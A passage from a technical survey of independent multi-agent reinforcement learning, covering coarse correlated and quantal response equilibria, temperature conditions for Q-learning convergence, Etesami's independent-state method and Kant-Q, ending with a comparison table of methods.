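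Uⁱ(π; s) ≥ Uⁱ(π̃ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ; s) − ε

for every agent i, every starting state s and every policy π̃ⁱ. Here Uⁱ is the agent's expected discounted reward, and π⁻ⁱ gives the others' actions under π. To reproduce V-learning's history-dependent policies, the agents pick rounds of training at random and use the policies from those rounds, for which they need shared random numbers.

This target allows behaviour that an ordinary equilibrium rules out. Suppose the first agent in the matching game has a third action that matches the partner's action 1, as its own action 1 does, but earns 1 less. The agents choose their actions based on a shared coin flip. On heads, the first agent takes its third action and the second takes action 1. On tails, both take action 2. The first agent earns 9.5 on average and the second earns 10. If either ignored the coin and committed to one action, it would earn at most 5,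 so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

But on heads, the first agent would always earn 1 more by taking action 1 instead. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no agent would rather ignore the coin. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no agent wants to switch after learning which action the coin assigns it.

Agents can also meet the target without settling. If the agents in Shapley's game spend equal time at each of the six action pairs in the cycle, each earns 1/2 per step on average, whereas any fixed action would have earned 1/3. Their average play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although at every step one of the agents could gain by switching actions. In two-agent zero-sum matrix games, when agents meet this weaker target, their separate action frequencies also form an ordinary equilibrium.

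In teams, a coarse correlated equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint policy, and so can an ordinary equilibrium. The logit-Q method is designed to get close to the best joint policy, but its agents have to observe one another's actions. They revise their own actions by the Boltzmann rule while slowly updating their Q-values. The proof divides time into ever longer stretches and compares the agents with imaginary ones whose Q-values stay fixed during each stretch, but the real agents don't have to follow this schedule.

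### Adding enough randomness

A quantal response equilibrium is a smoothed equilibrium in which every agent uses the Boltzmann rule. At a high temperature τ, agents respond only weakly to changes in one another's behaviour. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, use this to prove convergence in every game with a single state. Let Δ be the largest change in the reward of any of an agent's actions that one other agent can cause by switching its own action. If every agent's temperature satisfies

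τ > Δ(N − 1),

the game has a unique quantal response equilibrium, and the agents reach it from any starting point.

The theorem applies to an idealised, continuous-time version of Q-learning in which agents respond to the exact expected reward of every action. Real learners must estimate those rewards from noisy samples.

The condition can be stricter than necessary. In Shapley's game it requires τ > 1, although small deviations from the equilibrium die out whenever τ > 1/6. In the matching game it requires τ > 10, although τ > 5 would be enough.

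A designer may also not want this kind of convergence, because at these temperatures agents in the matching game end up choosing at random and earn only half of what they could.

The required temperature also rises with the number of agents. Suppose 100 agents each earn between 0 and 1, and any one of them can change another's reward from 0 to 1. The condition then requires τ > 99. At that temperature, an agent with two actions would choose the better one at most 50.3 per cent of the time, even if the better action earned 1 and the other earned 0.

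*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte et al., 2024) shows that the total number of agents need not matter. In its games, each agent plays a separate matrix game with each of its neighbours in a network and adds up the rewards. The number of neighbours replaces N − 1 in the convergence condition. In a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, τ > 2Δ is enough however many agents there are. If every agent is connected to every other, the original condition applies.

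The temperature needed for convergence also depends on the type of interaction. If every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, any positive temperature is enough. In simulations of two other games, the required temperature stayed the same as agents were added to a ring network, but rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents when every agent was connected to every other.

The same paper calculates how far a quantal response equilibrium is from an ordinary one. If an agent chooses action a with probability xₐ, the Boltzmann rule implies that the action's expected reward equals τ ln xₐ plus a constant that is the same for all actions. An agent that switched to its best action would therefore gain exactly

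τ [ maxₐ ln xₐ − Σₐ xₐ ln xₐ ].

The gain is 0 if the agent chooses all actions equally often, because the actions must then earn the same. It is at most about 0.28τ with two actions, 1.1τ with ten, and 2.6τ with a hundred. In a ring with two actions and Δ = 1, a temperature τ just above 2 therefore guarantees an ε-equilibrium with ε of about 0.56.

To get closer to an ordinary equilibrium, the paper proposes repeatedly lowering the temperature of whichever agent could gain most by switching, until the agents no longer settle. This reduced the possible gains from switching in randomly generated ring games with 15 agents. But someone has to monitor all the agents and adjust their temperatures, so the agents are no longer fully independent.

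In potential games, the agents don't need high temperatures to converge. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) proves that the agents' choices approach the set of quantal response equilibria at any positive temperature. A temporary rise in temperature can still change which equilibrium they reach, and the paper shows that the resulting gain or loss can be arbitrarily large.

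For example, in the modified matching game, where matching on action 2 earns only 1, agents can remain stuck on action 2 at a low temperature. That equilibrium disappears when the temperature τ rises above about 0.2, and the agents move to action 1. They stay there when the temperature falls again, so a brief period of extra randomness raises their reward tenfold.

An exploration phase can also leave the agents worse off. Suppose action 1 earns 10 if both agents choose it and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always earns 8. Above a temperature of about τ = 0.51, the equilibrium where both choose action 1 disappears. The agents then move to action 2 and stay there after the temperature falls, earning 8 instead of 10.

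### Agents with separate states

Etesami removes exploration phases for games in which each agent controls its own state process and affects the others only through their rewards. An earlier algorithm for these games kept policies fixed while the agents collected data, and signalled when to update. In the October 2026 version, every agent updates its policy after every step, with no initial waiting period and no signals.

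Each agent tracks how often it would visit each of its states and take each action there in the long run. Because the agents' states evolve independently, an agent's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies as long as the other agents' policies stay fixed. The agent can therefore improve its policy by shifting the frequencies towards state-action pairs that earn more. It also keeps every frequency above a minimum so that it continues to explore.

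The agent doesn't know its own transition probabilities, so it has to learn which frequencies are possible. It keeps a range of plausible values for these probabilities and revises the range only when its visit count for some state-action pair reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A million visits to a pair trigger only 20 revisions, and each agent makes them on its own schedule.

As with logit-Q, fixed policies appear only in the proof. Etesami compares the agents with imaginary ones that stopped changing their policies a short time ago. Since the real policies change slowly, both groups behave almost alike. The proof also requires uniform ergodicity, meaning that the influence of every agent's starting state fades at some minimum rate, whatever policy the agent follows.

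The learning time depends on the agents' individual state spaces rather than the joint one. Ten agents with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but no agent has to visit them all. However, the bound applies only after about 2 × 10¹³ steps if each agent has three states and two actions, the minimum frequency is 0.05, and an agent takes up to ten steps on average to visit all its states.

That bound applies to average play, which approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. If variational stability holds and the learning rates shrink, the current policies also converge, to a unique ε-equilibrium, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. This result does not cover games with several separate equilibria, such as the matching game.

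### Learning what everyone should do

In *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), each agent in a symmetric stochastic game learns which action would be best if everyone took it, instead of looking for a best reply. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state. After every step, it receives one extra bit indicating whether all agents took the same action, and it updates its table only if they did.

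Every update is then a sample from a single-agent Markov decision process in which a single action represents the actions of all agents. The other agents affect when an agent updates its table, but not what it learns on average. Tsitsiklis's theorem therefore applies, and all agents' tables converge to the same values with probability 1.

The resulting policy is a Kantian equilibrium, which means that no agent would prefer everyone to follow a different deterministic policy. It is not necessarily an ordinary equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kant-Q agents cooperate, although each could earn more by defecting alone. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' repeated version, Kant-Q agents earned 3 per round, while independent Q-learners learned to defect and earned 1.

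The agents' policies are guaranteed to agree eventually only if one common action is best in every state. In the matching game, both common actions are equally good, so if the rewards are noisy, the agents may rank the two actions differently and keep mismatching.

Agents that explore independently may also rarely take the same action. With eight actions and ρ = 0.5, five agents all pick a given action that none of them currently favours about once in a million visits to a state. Giving all agents the same random seed before training solves this, because they then draw the same random action at every step and can always update their tables. After a fixed number of steps, they stop exploring and follow what they have learned. This removes the need for repeated phases but adds one long, coordinated period of exploration.

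Bharadwaj and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated fishery, in which the remaining fish double every month up to a limit. With a shared seed, groups of 5 and 200 agents learned to take half the fish each month, and each agent caught 120 tons in a year. With independent exploration, Kant-Q agents caught 50 tons each in the smaller group and 20 in the larger one. Independent Q-learners caught 20 tons each, emptying the lake in the first month.

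Kant-Q assumes that every agent uses it. If one agent always defects, the others receive no updates about cooperation and can't detect or punish the defector.

### How the methods compare

None of these methods covers all weakly acyclic stochastic games, where learners that use exploration phases have been proved to converge. But several can handle games without a deterministic equilibrium.

| Method | Games | What each agent observes | Target | What converges |
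|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed Q-learning (Sayin and colleagues) | Two-agent zero-sum stochastic games | State, own actions and rewards | Exact or approximate equilibrium | Values and average policies, almost surely |
| Actor-dual-critic (Donmez and colleagues) | Two-agent zero-sum games and teams in which any state can follow any other | State, own actions and rewards | Approximate equilibrium | Current policies, almost surely |
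| Policy gradients | Markov potential games | State, own actions and rewards | Equilibrium | Policies, if steps are small enough |
| V-learning | General games with a fixed number of steps | State, own actions and rewards, plus shared random numbers to reproduce the result | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Average over training |
| Q-learning at high temperature | All single-state games | Expected reward of each action | Quantal response equilibrium | Current policies, in continuous time |
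| Independent state processes (Etesami) | Games in which agents affect only one another's rewards | Own state, actions and rewards | Coarse correlated equilibrium, or an ε-equilibrium under variational stability | Average play, or current policies under variational stability, with high probability |
| Kant-Q (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Symmetric stochastic games | State, own actions and rewards, and whether all actions matched | Kantian equilibrium | Q-tables, almost surely |
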